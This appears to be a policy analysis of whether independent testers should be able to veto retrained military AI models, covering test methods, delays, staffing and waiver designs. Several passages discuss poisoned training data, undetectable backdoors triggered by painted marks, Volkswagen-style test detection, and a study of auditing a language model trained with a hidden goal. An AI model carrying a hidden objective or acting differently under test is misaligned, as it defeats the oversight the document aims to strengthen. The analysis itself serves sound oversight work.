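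Even an unchanged model file may behave differently when the software running it is updated. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center notes that machine-learning libraries change quickly and that incompatible versions can introduce bugs. Testers should therefore repeat the comparison after a software update as well as after retraining.

Other methods require the training data. Researchers first developed one of them for Maven to identify which conditions a model's training data needs to include. They train many copies of the model, leave one condition out of each copy's training data, and measure how much worse that copy performs under that condition.

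The researchers later repeated this with 31 models and a public set of aircraft pictures. Leaving out a type of landscape or a time of day affected every measure of performance, while leaving out a season affected only recall, the share of real aircraft that the model found. From a result like that, the Army would have learned that a drone trained on summer pictures might miss launchers in winter. But testers cannot use this method on a vendor's closed model, and checking combinations, such as snow at dusk, requires an unmanageable number of models.

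Access also helps against deliberate tampering. The new pictures for version 8 came from the brigade's own flights, so the enemy had some control over what they showed. The National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023), another chapter of the Air Force study, warns that corrupted or poisoned data can make a retrained model significantly worse, and that this would be especially harmful if nobody noticed. Testers who can look through the 6,000 pictures might notice that one odd-looking decoy appears in 900 of them. If they see only the finished model, they have to guess what to look for.

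Courtney proposes that every model come with a bill of materials recording where the data came from, how the developers trained the model, which parts came from other companies, and how the model held up against deliberate attacks. Neither the Pentagon's manual nor Congress's AI security rules make such attacks a required phase of testing, so a model could pass and still be easy for an enemy to fool. A bill of materials would be most useful when the vendor is honest, because testers would have no easy way to check a false entry about data they have never seen.

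Different labels can hinder testing even when everyone cooperates. If the Army and Navy label vehicles differently, the Navy has to convert its data before it can test an Army model on Navy pictures. Courtney considers common standards for these records the single most valuable improvement in data sharing.

### Whether operational testers need to see inside

Operational testers can judge much about a retrained model without knowing how it works inside, because they test whether soldiers can complete a mission with it. Soldiers exposed the Javelin missile's faulty wiring harness, for example, by carrying the missile a realistic distance and firing it.

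Volkswagen's diesel cars are an even better example. Their software ran the full pollution controls only when it detected the official emissions test. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published exhaust measurements from ordinary roads that showed emissions many times above the legal limit. They didn't need to read the software to learn that the laboratory result was wrong.

Specialists who only score pictures can also miss what users notice, such as boxes that appear half a second late. Machine-learning engineers have no particular advantage in measuring operators' workload, fatigue and frustration. The DOT&E annual report says that surveys are often the only way to measure these, and that operational testing will always focus on the people who fight.

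Testers can catch a fault in a retrained model if it is common enough to appear in conditions they can create and someone present can recognize it. They could catch Version 8's trouble with logging trucks, for example, if they put enough trucks in the snow. They would still need some machine-learning knowledge, or they might count 300 frames of ten trucks as 300 separate trials. A few specialists on the agency's staff could provide that knowledge.

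The answer fails for rare triggers. The Volkswagens polluted on every ordinary drive, but a backdoor triggered by a painted mark does nothing until a marked vehicle appears. If one vehicle in 10,000 carried the mark, a test with 299 vehicles would have a 3 percent chance of including one, and a test with 2,995 would have a 26 percent chance. In practice, the saboteur would choose when the mark appears and could keep it out of every test.

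More trials may never be enough to rule out a hidden backdoor in a retrained model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can hide a backdoor that nobody can feasibly find by running the model on inputs. Testers would have to guard against this kind of tampering mainly by controlling who trains the model and what data they use.

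General-purpose language models pose a different problem because nobody can list everything staff will ask of them. Suppose a headquarters uses one model for 40 kinds of task. Showing that it fails less than 1 percent of the time at each would take 11,960 trials without a failure. If an officer needs five minutes to judge each answer, testing one version would take about 1,000 hours. The model may also answer the same question differently the next time, whereas a fixed image model normally gives the same picture the same label.

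A model's success at one task is also weak evidence that it will succeed at another. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions, and to as many as 94 percent of questions about things that do not exist. The benchmark dates from April 2025 and newer models probably do better, but a tester still could not infer a model's reliability at one task from its reliability at another.

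The Pentagon's manual does not yet cover generative AI, so testers have no official method for evaluating it. They could make the job manageable by approving particular uses instead of the whole model. For instance, they might approve a model for summarizing intelligence reports but withhold approval for ranking targets until they had tested it on that task.

### Trials with planted faults

An experiment could show whether the test agencies are good enough at judging retrained models. The Army could plant faults in some old versions of the drone's model and see whether its testers find them without being told which versions have them. Some versions might mistake trucks for launchers under snow, some might draw boxes around objects too late, and a few might contain a backdoor.

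In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only put questions to the model, failed. The study covered one model and four teams of AI researchers, so it is weak evidence about military testers, but it suggests that access may matter as much as skill.

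The Army's trial would need to be bigger. To show with 95 percent confidence that a team catches more than 90 percent of planted faults, the team would have to find 29 out of 29. The trial would also need at least as many sound versions, because a team that rejected everything would catch every fault. The Army could give some teams the training data and others only the model. It could also add machine-learning specialists to some of the usual teams of operational testers.

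The faulty versions should also have passed the contractor's own tests, because a second approver is useful only for catching faults that the first one misses. Almost any tester would look good in a trial full of obvious errors. No military test agency seems to have published results from a trial that meets these conditions.

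## How much delay a veto would cause

Suppose the contractor delivers version 8 of the drone's model and the brigade gets a usable version five weeks later. The testers are busy with another program for the first two weeks and spend the third flying the model over snow. The contractor then takes two weeks to fix the model's trouble with trucks. An impatient commander might blame the testers for the whole delay, including the contractor's two weeks.

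The veto itself adds only the three weeks of waiting and testing, because the contractor would have had to correct the fault whoever found it. Without a veto, the Army could have used the faulty version in the meantime, but preventing that is the purpose of a veto. If the testers reject a good version by mistake, the veto also adds the delay from needless corrections.

### Why weapon programs slip

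In 2011 the Pentagon's acquisition chief, Ashton Carter, commissioned an independent assessment of complaints that testers made excessive demands. The team reviewed 40 delayed major programs and found test-related delays in only seven, according to a memo signed by Carter and J. Michael Gilmore, then the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (Military Periscope 2011). Carter's signature makes the finding somewhat more credible because he was responsible for the programs.

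The test office also ran its own studies, the first of which covered 41 programs in April 2011. DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014), a larger study, started with the 320 programs then on the oversight list. It selected the 115 that had slipped by at least six months and had a full-production decision after 2000, leaving out a few classified cases. It then compared each program's schedules from different dates and recorded every reason for the slip.

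The table combines those counts with a statistical analysis of delay lengths from DOT&E's *FY 2014 Annual Report*. A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a strong link between a reason and the length of a delay.

| Reason for delay | Programs, out of 115 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble conducting a test | 26 | Above 0.30 |
| Fault found in operational testing | 49 | 0.11 |
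| Fault found in developmental testing | 70 | Above 0.30 |
| Funding, scheduling or management | 72 | 0.08 |
| Manufacturing, software, integration or quality control | 61 | 0.001 |
| Very large cost overrun | 34 | 0.08 |

Most programs were delayed for several reasons, and none was delayed solely by trouble conducting a test. DOT&E concluded that fixing faults, not testing, delays programs. It also wrote that faults found in testing significantly lengthened delays. That overstates its result, because the effect of faults found in operational tests narrowly missed DOT&E's own threshold for significance (p < 0.10).

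The test office was an interested party. Inside Defense noted that the study could help the office's supporters in an expected fight in Congress over its independence. The study also included only delayed programs, so it can't show whether testing makes a delay more likely.

Another limitation of the study matters more for retrained models. The analysts counted delays caused by problems with tests, such as broken instruments or missing targets, but not the time the schedule already allowed for testing. If a program planned a six-month test and the test took six months, the study would record no delay. A two-week retraining cycle has no time set aside for a month of testing, so every day of a new test would add delay.

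The study is more useful on delays caused by waiting for test resources. Navy programs had trouble conducting tests in 16 of 43 cases, compared with 10 of 72 for other programs. In at least 12 of the Navy's 16 cases, a ship, target, aircraft or unit was unavailable. The Navy tests with the fleet, which also has other work. A drone test would need fewer resources, but an Army tester could still wait weeks for a platoon, a snowy range and realistic launchers.

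Fixing the problems a test finds can take far longer than the test itself. One example is Spider, an Army munition that soldiers control remotely. Its developers had concentrated on technical requirements, and in operational tests soldiers could not operate it properly. DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2018), a draft update, lists six operational tests between September 2005 and November 2012, on average 17 months apart. The Army worked on software and training between tests, and full production was delayed by seven years.

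The *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, gives another cause of delay. Years can pass between setting a weapon's requirements and its final operational test. By then the enemy has changed, so a weapon that meets its specification may no longer suit its mission, and correcting that takes time and money. A model retrained last week has had much less time to become outdated.

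GAO, which has no stake in the test office, reached a fairly similar conclusion about the office's oversight in *DOD Operational Testing* (2015). It asked service officials which of the 454 programs overseen in fiscal years 2010 to 2014 had had significant disputes with the office. They named 42. GAO examined ten of the most serious disputes and found that the office had valid concerns in all ten, but that only three had considerable actual or potential effects on cost or schedule. In one, the Navy wanted to postpone a trial that would set off explosives near its new aircraft carrier to test how well the ship withstood the shock. Holding the trial on time could have delayed the carrier's deployment by one to six months.

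GAO counted disputes, but a program can wait a long time without one. Service officials told the auditors that final approval of test plans sometimes took too long, and that senior officials in the test office rejected plans its own staff had accepted. The office approved 620 test documents in those five years and disapproved 14, so slow approval was probably a more common problem than outright refusal.

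Testers sometimes have to wait for the program they are testing. The Air Force's T-7 training jet is years late largely because of extra engineering analysis, too few working aircraft and a lack of spare parts, according to GAO findings reported in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026). The Air Force decided to start production in April 2026 anyway, two years before most developmental testing is due to finish.

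### How fast models change

The Navy's work on underwater mine-hunting drones is the best-documented military example of rapid retraining. A sandy seabed looks different from a rocky one, and enemies change their mines, so a model that works in one sea may fail in another. *DoD using AI, machine learning to speed up improvements to uncrewed vehicles* (Taylor, 2024) reported that updating the drones' software used to mean removing it from the vehicle, mailing it to engineers and getting it back six months later. By 2024 the Navy could send a new model to a drone when it surfaced. Major Nick Ksiazek, who led the project, told Bloomberg that deployment time had fallen from six months to less than a week.

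The war with Iran made that speed valuable. In April 2026, while the Navy was clearing mines from the Strait of Hormuz, it awarded Domino Data Lab, an AI company, a contract worth up to $99.7 million to expand this work. Domino's chief operating officer estimated that, with its product, drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones in a week instead of a year (Stone (2026), in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options*).

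Lockheed Martin, another vendor, says in *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats and More* that updates to the Aegis combat system on warships have also sped up, from months to days or hours, with automated testing.

These figures show how quickly the military can update a model, but not how often it does, how much of the old six months was spent on testing, or who now tests the faster updates. For general-purpose models from commercial vendors, the Pentagon's 30-day deployment rule is the closest thing to an official update interval.

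No general survey of how long operational tests last seems to exist. The fieldwork can be short, as when soldiers tried the Army's goggles on two 72-hour missions. The paperwork often takes longer. Even urgent programs under the Director's oversight must submit test plans 60 days before testing starts, according to *Urgent Capability Acquisition (UCA)*, a guide from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition school. The drone contractor would go through about four retraining cycles in that time.

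The Patriot air-defense missile shows that the Army can test each major software version when versions come slowly. After soldiers operating Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the Army changed the software, and it has put each major version through a limited test with soldiers. DOT&E lists five numbered versions on a timeline covering more than 15 years, while the drone's contractor could produce five in ten weeks. To keep up, testers would have to approve one reusable test plan in advance and run most of it by computer.

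### What 200 approvals a year would take

GAO counted 173 programs on the Director's oversight list in fiscal 2025. If 17 of them, about a tenth, each released one retrained model a month, testers would have to decide on 204 models a year, or about four a week. In fiscal 2017, when the test office oversaw 302 programs, it approved 95 operational test plans and 31 master plans, according to DOT&E's *FY17 Activity Summary*. Approving a plan is a different job from judging a finished model, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale.

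The staff needed depend on how the testers work. The estimates below rest on these assumptions:

- One person works 220 days a year.
- A full operational test occupies 20 testers for 20 working days, not counting the soldiers who take part.
- An automated test needs two people for two days to review the results.
- Each program also needs three full-time people to collect fresh test data and maintain the automated tests.
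- One release in ten is a major change.

| Approach | Testers needed | Working days per release |
|---|---|---|
| Full test of every version | 371 | 20 |
| Automated test with human review | 55 | 2 |
| Automated test of every version, plus a full test of major changes | 92 | 2, or 22 for a major change |

Fully testing every version is implausible. It would take more than half as many people as the Air Force's whole test agency had in 2022, and each monthly version would be nearly out of date by the time its test ended. The Director once rejected a plan for rapid F-35 fighter upgrades as "not executable due to inadequate test resources", according to POGO's *F-35 Still No Finish Line in Sight*.

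With automated tests, 51 of the 55 people maintain data and fewer than four review results. Doubling the number of releases would therefore add only about four people, although faster retraining might also wear out the test data sooner. The number of programs affects staffing much more. The service test agencies could manage 55 or even 92 specialists between them, but either number exceeds the 45 civilian posts the Director's office had in January 2026.

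The third estimate depends heavily on which releases count as major. If one release in four needed a full test, the testers would need 147 people. DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* offers a starting point for defining "major". Under that guidance, after a major weapon enters service, the service test agency tests upgrades that "materially change system performance" or that could badly degrade the weapon if they fail. A retrained model has to go through the automated test first to show whether its performance has changed materially.

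New versions would still face long waits if the testers had just enough people for the average workload. In a simple queue, where versions arrive at random and some reviews take much longer than others, the average wait is *r*/(1 − *r*) times the average review, where *r* is the share of time the reviewers are busy. If reviews take two days on average and one team is busy half the time, a new version waits an average of two days before its review starts. At 80 percent busy it waits eight days, and at 90 percent it waits 18. Contractors who release on a fixed schedule could avoid much of this by booking reviews in advance. Urgent fixes can't be booked in advance, so the testers need some people with spare time, whom a cost-cutting exercise would remove.

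### When the old model has stopped working

Delay does the most harm when the enemy has changed tactics and the approved model no longer works well. Suppose the Navy's drones pass 40 mines of a new type each week, and the old model recognizes half of them while the retrained one recognizes 90 percent. Each week of delay means the drones miss 16 more mines than they would have with the retrained model.

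A rough calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how long a test is worth waiting for. Suppose a new version is worth one point for each day of use, one version in five has a serious flaw, and such a flaw does 60 points of damage before anyone notices. A two-day automated test that catches 60 percent of these flaws prevents 7.2 points of expected damage but loses two points to delay. A four-week field test that catches 95 percent prevents 11.4 points but loses 28. If the testers already have the quick test, the field test is worth the extra 26 days only when a flaw would do more than about 370 points of damage.

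The mine hunters and the Army's drone probably fall on different sides of that line. Sailors review the images that the underwater drones flag, so a false alarm mostly wastes their time instead of endangering a truck driver. Retraining the mine model on a new type of mine could also make it miss an old type, which is dangerous because the Navy might then declare a channel clear when it isn't. But a computer can check for that overnight with old sonar recordings.

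A veto could include several ways to get a model to troops sooner.

After the quick test, a senior commander outside the brigade could approve an emergency release of version 8 for 14 days while the testers finish their work. The Army has often fielded weapons before testing ended. In 2009 it sent troops 66 Spider systems, the same year testers rated Spider neither effective nor suitable. Units reported little use of them. In 2013 it sent deployed forces about 1,300 guidance fuzes for artillery shells, two years before the fuze passed its initial operational test.

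But temporary permission can last for years. The Army accepted its first THAAD missile-defense units in fiscal 2012 on condition that developers finish some tests and repairs. In early 2018, DOT&E still listed the last of those conditions as due to close that year. The drone's software could enforce the limit by refusing to start a mission with version 8 after day 14. The limit would have to cover the whole program, because a contractor who retrains every two weeks could otherwise replace each expiring emergency version with another.

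**Limited release to one unit.** If one of the brigade's 12 platoons flies version 8 during the test, the brigade gets a twelfth of the benefit and takes roughly a twelfth of the risk. That is a good choice when the old model still works fairly well, but not when it is nearly useless. For mines, the Navy could do better by running both versions on the same sonar images and sending sailors anything that either one flags. Sailors would spend more time on review, but they would still see every detection the old model makes.

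**Keeping the last approved model on the drone**, as in the continuous pipeline, limits the damage from a bad early release because the unit can switch back. It doesn't help a brigade whose approved model can't detect the enemy's new camouflage, so this option has to be combined with one of the faster routes.

### Measurements that would settle the dispute

Neither side can currently say how long testers take to approve a retrained model, because no armed force seems to publish the figures. The Pentagon could start by recording when the contractor delivers each version, when the testers have the data they need, when the test starts and ends, when any corrected version arrives, and when the testers approve it. Those dates would distinguish time spent waiting for testers from time spent waiting for a program office to hand over its data. The slowest tenth of approvals would matter as much as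 the average, since they may include urgent fixes.

To measure the harm from delay, analysts could run the new version on recordings of the brigade's flights from while approval was pending, and count the launchers it finds that the old version missed. They would need ground reports to confirm that the launchers were real. A panel that didn't know the testers' verdicts could examine a sample of approved and rejected versions to estimate how often the testers blocked a good model or passed a bad one.

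The Pentagon could then run a year-long trial, randomly assigning releases from several programs to either a veto or advice alone, with the same testers and tests under both. If a veto added two days to a typical release and stopped one seriously flawed version in 20 that officials would otherwise have fielded, delay would be a weak objection for armed drones. If it added three weeks and mostly stopped versions that the panel judged sound, the Army would do better to have testers only advise.

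## Whether a veto would survive pressure to waive it

Suppose Congress gives the Army's testers a veto over new versions of the drone's model. They reject version 8 because it mistakes logging trucks for missile launchers, but the brigade still wants it. The program manager can ask someone senior to waive the requirement for the testers' consent, or look for a way to field version 8 that doesn't require it. There are several such ways, and most leave no record that anyone skipped a test.

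### Ways around a test

A formal waiver is the most open of them. Somebody has to sign it, so Congress can later ask that person why.

The program manager could instead call version 8 "maintenance", since the drone and the model's three labels haven't changed. The live-fire law in the U.S. Code makes this kind of redefinition possible because the Secretary of Defense decides whether an upgrade is significant enough to need new tests. If the Secretary decides that it isn't, the program doesn't need a waiver and the Secretary doesn't have to notify Congress. A veto over retrained models would be harder to evade if it applied whenever the model file changed. Exemptions like those in the Coons-Reed bill would give officials new categories to argue about. Trivial changes would then need approval too, but a pre-approved change plan could let most of them through automatically.

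Rapid prototyping and other flexible arrangements may well be the right ways to buy a cheap drone, but they also make it easier to leave the testers out. The ban in the U.S. Code on full production before operational testing covers only major weapons, and few programs on the middle-tier route come under the Director's oversight. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, tells contractors to plan for more use of these flexible arrangements. It adds that from the fiscal 2028 budget, the officials who run each portfolio of programs must set aside money for rapid upgrades, including software.

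The Army might avoid a veto by calling a model a prototype or an experiment. The Department of War's January memorandum says the Pentagon will measure success through "continuous field experimentation", with AI in operators' hands and updates that arrive faster than the enemy can adapt. Trying a model with real soldiers is a good way to test it. But if the brigade flies version 8 over the front and strikes what it finds, the truck drivers are in the same danger whatever the Army calls the flight. A law could close this gap by treating any version that helps choose a real target as in operational use.

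Test teams sometimes don't do a required test. In October 2023 DOT&E's Director told the F-35 fighter's test team to keep measuring how visible two aircraft of each variant were to radar in flight. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* reports that about a year later the team had made no further measurements, in violation of both the master test plan and the Director's instructions. The drone's software could prevent this kind of neglect by blocking any model that the testers had not signed.

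A program can also buy most of what it wants before the test ends, and the F-35 is the largest example.

### What happened to the F-35's production gate

Congress meant the early batches of a weapon to be small. The U.S. Code describes low-rate production as the "minimum quantity necessary" for testing and for getting the factory going. If the planned early quantity is more than 10 percent of the total, the Secretary must give Congress the reasons but can then go ahead.

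The Pentagon plans to buy 2,470 F-35s, so 10 percent would be 247. Lockheed Martin builds up to 156 a year for all its customers, and at that rate 247 would take about 19 months.

Operational testing took far longer than that. The jet had been stuck in it since 2018, according to Defense One's *F-35 finally approved for full-rate production, years late* (2024). The main obstacle was a simulator for combat scenarios that the program could not recreate in the air. Engineers got it ready in September 2023, and the team ran the last 64 scenarios that month, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2024). The Director submitted a classified report in February 2024. On March 12, William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, approved full-rate production after considering the results, according to the Department of Defense's *F-35 Program Achieves Milestone C and Full-Rate Production*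 (2024).

By then Lockheed Martin had been building the jet for nearly 13 years, in 15 batches, and had delivered almost 1,000 to American and foreign customers. Defense One called the approval "more of a technicality", because the factory was already at maximum capacity.

The Pentagon obeyed the legal bar. LaPlante approved full-rate production only after the test was complete. Without that requirement, the program might have abandoned the simulator. But the bar had almost no effect on how many jets the services received before anyone knew the results. If the final scenarios had exposed a serious weakness, the Pentagon would have had to repair the existing fleet or accept the problem.

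Holding production at 247 would have had serious drawbacks too. The services would have waited years for new fighters, and the factory would have stood idle or closed, while engineers struggled with a simulator. Officials had a defensible reason to buy another batch each year, and after enough batches the final decision made little difference.

Something similar could happen to the drone's model much faster. The Army might let one platoon try version 8 before the testers finish, then three platoons, then all 12. A statute would therefore need to limit how many drones could run an unapproved version, and it should not let the program manager raise the limit.

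### A year of refused jets

During a later F-35 upgrade, Technology Refresh 3, a refusal held and the program postponed a test. The upgrade gives the jet new processors, memory and cockpit displays. Lockheed Martin planned to deliver the first upgraded jets in July 2023, but the software did not work properly on the new hardware. GAO reported that some test pilots had to restart their radar and electronic-warfare systems in flight.

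The services refused to accept new F-35s for a year. Lockheed Martin had to park and guard them, and GAO warned that the company would run out of space if the jets' software was delayed past April 2024. The refusal came from the services and the program office rather than from testers with a veto. It was probably easier to sustain because the services had older F-35s to fly and the contractor bore some of the inconvenience.

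In July 2024 the services agreed to take jets with cut-down software that disabled combat functions available on older F-35s. Pilots could use the first of these jets for training. By the end of September, Lockheed Martin had delivered 41 upgraded jets, and DOT&E wrote that none delivered to the US services was combat-capable. DOT&E expected dedicated operational testing to start in mid to late fiscal 2026, about two years after deliveries began, partly because the program office had not planned adequately for the testing.

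The refusal kept unusable jets out of the squadrons for a year, and then the services lowered the standard. Accepting a jet for training alone is a sensible compromise if everyone keeps to the restriction. But squadrons received jets with fewer combat functions than their existing jets, and DOT&E could not say when the missing functions would return.

Another example from the F-35 program is more encouraging and closer to the case of a retrained model. DOT&E requires an operational cybersecurity test of each major update to the software that manages the jet's maintenance and spare parts, and it reported that the program had complied so far. This is fairly good evidence that a test tied to each software release can survive for years. However, the program plans to update the replacement software every six months, and each update takes about 18 months to develop, which leaves time for a test.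 It is also easier for a program to undergo a test than to accept a veto.

### The Barrier Removal Board

The F-35's production bar was a law, so the Pentagon could not simply ignore it, but the Pentagon's manual on testing AI is only policy. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board with authority to "waive non-statutory requirements and escalate blockers ...". He also told officials to approach risk "as if we were at war".

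Hegseth's memorandum does not require the board to consult the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, give reasons, set an end date or publish its decisions. It makes no exception for weapons.

If the Pentagon put a tester's veto in its AI manual, the board could waive it for the drone. The board meets monthly and the contractor delivers a version every two weeks, so members would probably find it easier to exempt the whole drone program than to consider each version. The Director's lawyers might argue that the board cannot override an office that Congress made independent, but there is little in the memorandum to support that argument.

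If Congress put the same veto in a statute, the board could not waive it. The board could still take the problem to the Secretary, who could press the testers to agree, use any waiver the statute allowed, or ask Congress to change the law. Each option would take more time and involve more people than a vote at a monthly meeting.

The services can also rewrite their own fielding rules without going to Congress. In July 2026 the Army signed a new policy on materiel release, the formal decision that equipment is ready for units. *Army Seeks to Accelerate Capability Delivery With New Materiel Release Policy* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the policy gave this decision to the portfolio acquisition executives. These executives are also responsible for delivering the equipment.

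The Pentagon does not appear to have published any record of what the Barrier Removal Board has waived. Kane and Chaudhry credit the board with removing barriers, but they don't name a testing rule that it waived. The board may have spent its first months on paperwork that deserved to go. For example, Kane and Chaudhry write that permission to run one system on a government network can take 12 to 18 months, in which time the drone's contractor could train 26 to 39 versions. They would speed up that security check but keep a separate, independent check on whether the model works, which they call "the gate that cannot be relaxed". Hegseth's memorandum allows the board to waive either check unless a law requires that check.

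*Governance as a “Blocker”*, a 2026 article from George Washington University's law school, criticizes the board for turning oversight into an exception that officials negotiate. It argues that the Pentagon has expanded its power to waive rules while retirements, buyouts and layoffs reduce the acquisition staff needed to use that power well. It calls the resulting gap a "procurement integrity risk" and predicts that it will grow as the workforce shrinks.

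Deciding whether to waive a test takes expertise. In the drone example, an official can't judge whether version 8 can safely skip a trial over snow without a good idea of what the trial might find. Someone who has never seen a model fail on snow-covered trucks may regard the trial as paperwork. According to Oliverio, the Pentagon's responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten positions. With so few staff, it could not advise on many waiver requests.

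A defender of the board could answer that a short-staffed department should waive more rules so that the remaining people can concentrate on the checks that matter. That is reasonable for duplicate paperwork, but for weapons tests the board would still need people who could tell which ones matter. Until the Pentagon publishes the board's decisions, outsiders cannot show that it has granted a bad waiver or refused one.

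Putting a veto in law would not guarantee that the Pentagon obeyed it. The fiscal 2026 defense act set deadlines for creating a place to test AI, a team to evaluate it and a subcommittee to assign responsibility for overseeing it. Kane and Chaudhry report that by August all three deadlines had passed and none of the three existed. Congress has also written into law that one part of the Pentagon should accept another's security approval, but Kane and Chaudhry report that officials often still repeat the whole review.

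The Pentagon could miss those deadlines just by doing nothing. But doing nothing would uphold a veto if the drones could load only models with the testers' digital signature, because version 8 would stay off them until the testers signed it. Congress could also ban spending money to field an unsigned model. An official who wanted to field one anyway would then have to break the law by ordering technicians to remove the signature check, and those technicians would be witnesses.

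### How to design a waiver

Waiver rules elsewhere in the government vary widely. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the department's chief AI officer can waive any requirement in its new AI directive, even a ban on a particular use. If the Army adopted that design, one official could cancel the testers' veto whenever it became inconvenient. In July 2026, by contrast, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to restrict waivers of its rules on critical materials, according to *Executive Order Seeks to Advance Domestic Critical Material Sourcing, Limit Waivers* (Edwards, 2026). Although his administration set up a board to grant waivers, it evidently thinks they can do harm in some areas.

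Congress has already limited secrecy about waivers for autonomous weapons. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, listed in AGORA, a database of AI laws, requires the Secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any waiver under Directive 3000.09. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and say how long it should last. It must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex.

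The directive is policy, so the Pentagon can still waive it, but it can no longer lawfully keep the waiver from Congress. Two disputes are likely. Lawyers might claim that a decision by the Barrier Removal Board is not a waiver "under" the directive. Officials might also decide that a retrained model falls within an earlier approval, in which case they would need no waiver and Congress would get no notice. Even when notice is required, if it takes thirty days to arrive, version 10 could already have replaced version 8 on the drone.

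Several older laws also set conditions on waivers. According to PolicyRisk, a company that helped build a weapon generally cannot advise on its testing without a written waiver that ensures impartiality, and the Pentagon's Inspector General reviews those waivers. For some shipbuilding contracts, a service secretary can waive a two-ship limit only by certifying to Congress that the ship's basic and functional design is complete. A similar rule might allow a waiver for version 8 only if it has passed the overnight test on the testers' hidden pictures, which would stop an official from waiving every check.

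The live-fire law shows how a waiver rule can loosen over time. The Secretary once had to send Congress the certification for a waiver before a system entered development. Congress changed the timing in 2002, and for programs that start at a later stage, the certification can now follow the decision to proceed. Timing matters for the drone too, because a committee notified before version 8 is fielded still has time to contact the Secretary.

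Requirements to notify Congress can also expire. The Secretary is supposed to explain a large early production run in a regular report to Congress on major programs, but GAO notes that the requirement to submit those reports under that law ended with the fiscal 2023 report. A law on model vetoes should therefore not rely on a report that Congress might let lapse.

The table compares five designs for the drone.

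| Waiver design | What happens to version 8 | How officials could get around the limit |
|---|---|---|
| No waiver | It stays off the drones until the testers agree | Call it maintenance or an experiment |
| Written waiver by the Secretary | It can go out the same day, under the Secretary's name | Have the Secretary sign requests in bulk, or delegate the job |
| Notice to Congress | It goes out, and the committees can ask questions | Give a vague reason and classify the rest |
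| Automatic expiry | The drones stop loading it after a set time unless the testers approve | Replace each expiring version with a new one |
| Public count of waivers | It goes out, and the public later sees one more waiver | Cover many versions with a single waiver |

These designs work better together. Only the Secretary could sign a waiver, and each waiver could cover only one version, after it had passed the overnight test. The committees could get the reason within three days, and the waiver could expire after 14 days. The public count would then need to include every version, and a separate yearly limit on emergency days would stop the contractor from using one waiver after another.

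This would add work for the Secretary, which is partly the purpose. If the services sent the Secretary 100 requests a year, waivers would become routine, and the Secretary's staff would have good reason to complain about either the services or the testers.

### The first emergency

People who want a veto with no waiver reasonably fear that many commanders would press for waivers if an official could grant them, since a commander can describe almost any delay as an emergency.

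But a veto that could not be waived would probably not last. Suppose launchers are hitting a town every night, version 7 cannot find them under the enemy's new netting, and a corrected version 8.1 can. Version 8.1 has passed the overnight test, but its field trial needs two more weeks. Few Secretaries would let the attacks continue until the trial ended. Most would look for a lawyer willing to exempt version 8.1 by calling it an experiment, and they would probably find one. Program managers could then cite that precedent when the need was less urgent, and field models with no signature, end date or notice to Congress.

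Congress let the President suspend the live-fire law in wartime. That exception is much broader than the drone case requires, since it could remove the testing requirement for every weapon for as long as the war lasted.

The evidence for this prediction about how officials would behave is limited. The services refused for a year to accept unfinished F-35s, but they had other jets and no enemy was exploiting the gap. The Predator drone's early use in Afghanistan is closer to the emergency considered here. Commanders used the drone despite a bad test report, and they were probably right to. They would likely have used it even if the law had forbidden it.

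The emergency argument justifies postponing a field trial, but it is a much weaker argument for letting one person or office load a model alone. A leader who had an improper reason for wanting armed drones to ignore certain vehicles would very likely claim an emergency. An emergency release should therefore still need a second signature from outside the program, perhaps from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The testers should receive the model file and the training data before the release. Checking who changed the data may take a few hours, and even the town under attack can probably wait that long.

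None of this would stop a President who could order both signers to agree. In that case, the quick notice to Congress would be more useful than the signatures, but someone in the chain would have to be willing to send it.

### What a record of waivers would show

A year with no waivers could mean that the veto works, that the testers approve everything, or that program managers send difficult versions out as experiments. To tell these apart, outsiders would need to know how many versions the testers approved, how many they refused, and how many went out under a change plan and how many on a waiver.

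The testers would also need an independent count of the models in use. Each drone could record the digital fingerprint of every model it loads and send them the list. If the brigade's drones loaded 26 different files in a year, and the records list 21 versions approved or within the change plan and two on waivers, then three reached the drones some other way. This comparison would expose relabeling and neglect as well as unauthorized experiments, as long as the program office could not edit the lists.

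The testers should finish testing every version fielded under a waiver, even if a newer one has replaced it. Suppose they normally find serious faults in one version in 20. If they find them in three of 12 waived versions, chance alone would produce a result that bad only about one time in 50. More likely, officials were using waivers to get weak models past the testers. If the testers find no serious faults in the 12, that is encouraging but weak evidence that waivers are not being misused, because the true fault rate could still be as high as 22 percent.

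If waivers were used properly, they would cluster around real changes in the enemy's behavior, such as new netting or a new type of launcher. Most would end within 14 days because the testers had approved the new version or the brigade had gone back to the old one. If waivers clustered just before contract deadlines or demonstrations for senior officials, the claimed emergencies would look doubtful.

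The record should include some refusals that powerful people opposed. If the testers blocked a version that a general wanted, the Secretary declined to waive the block, and the drones' own lists of installed software show that nobody loaded it, then the veto withstood pressure at least once.
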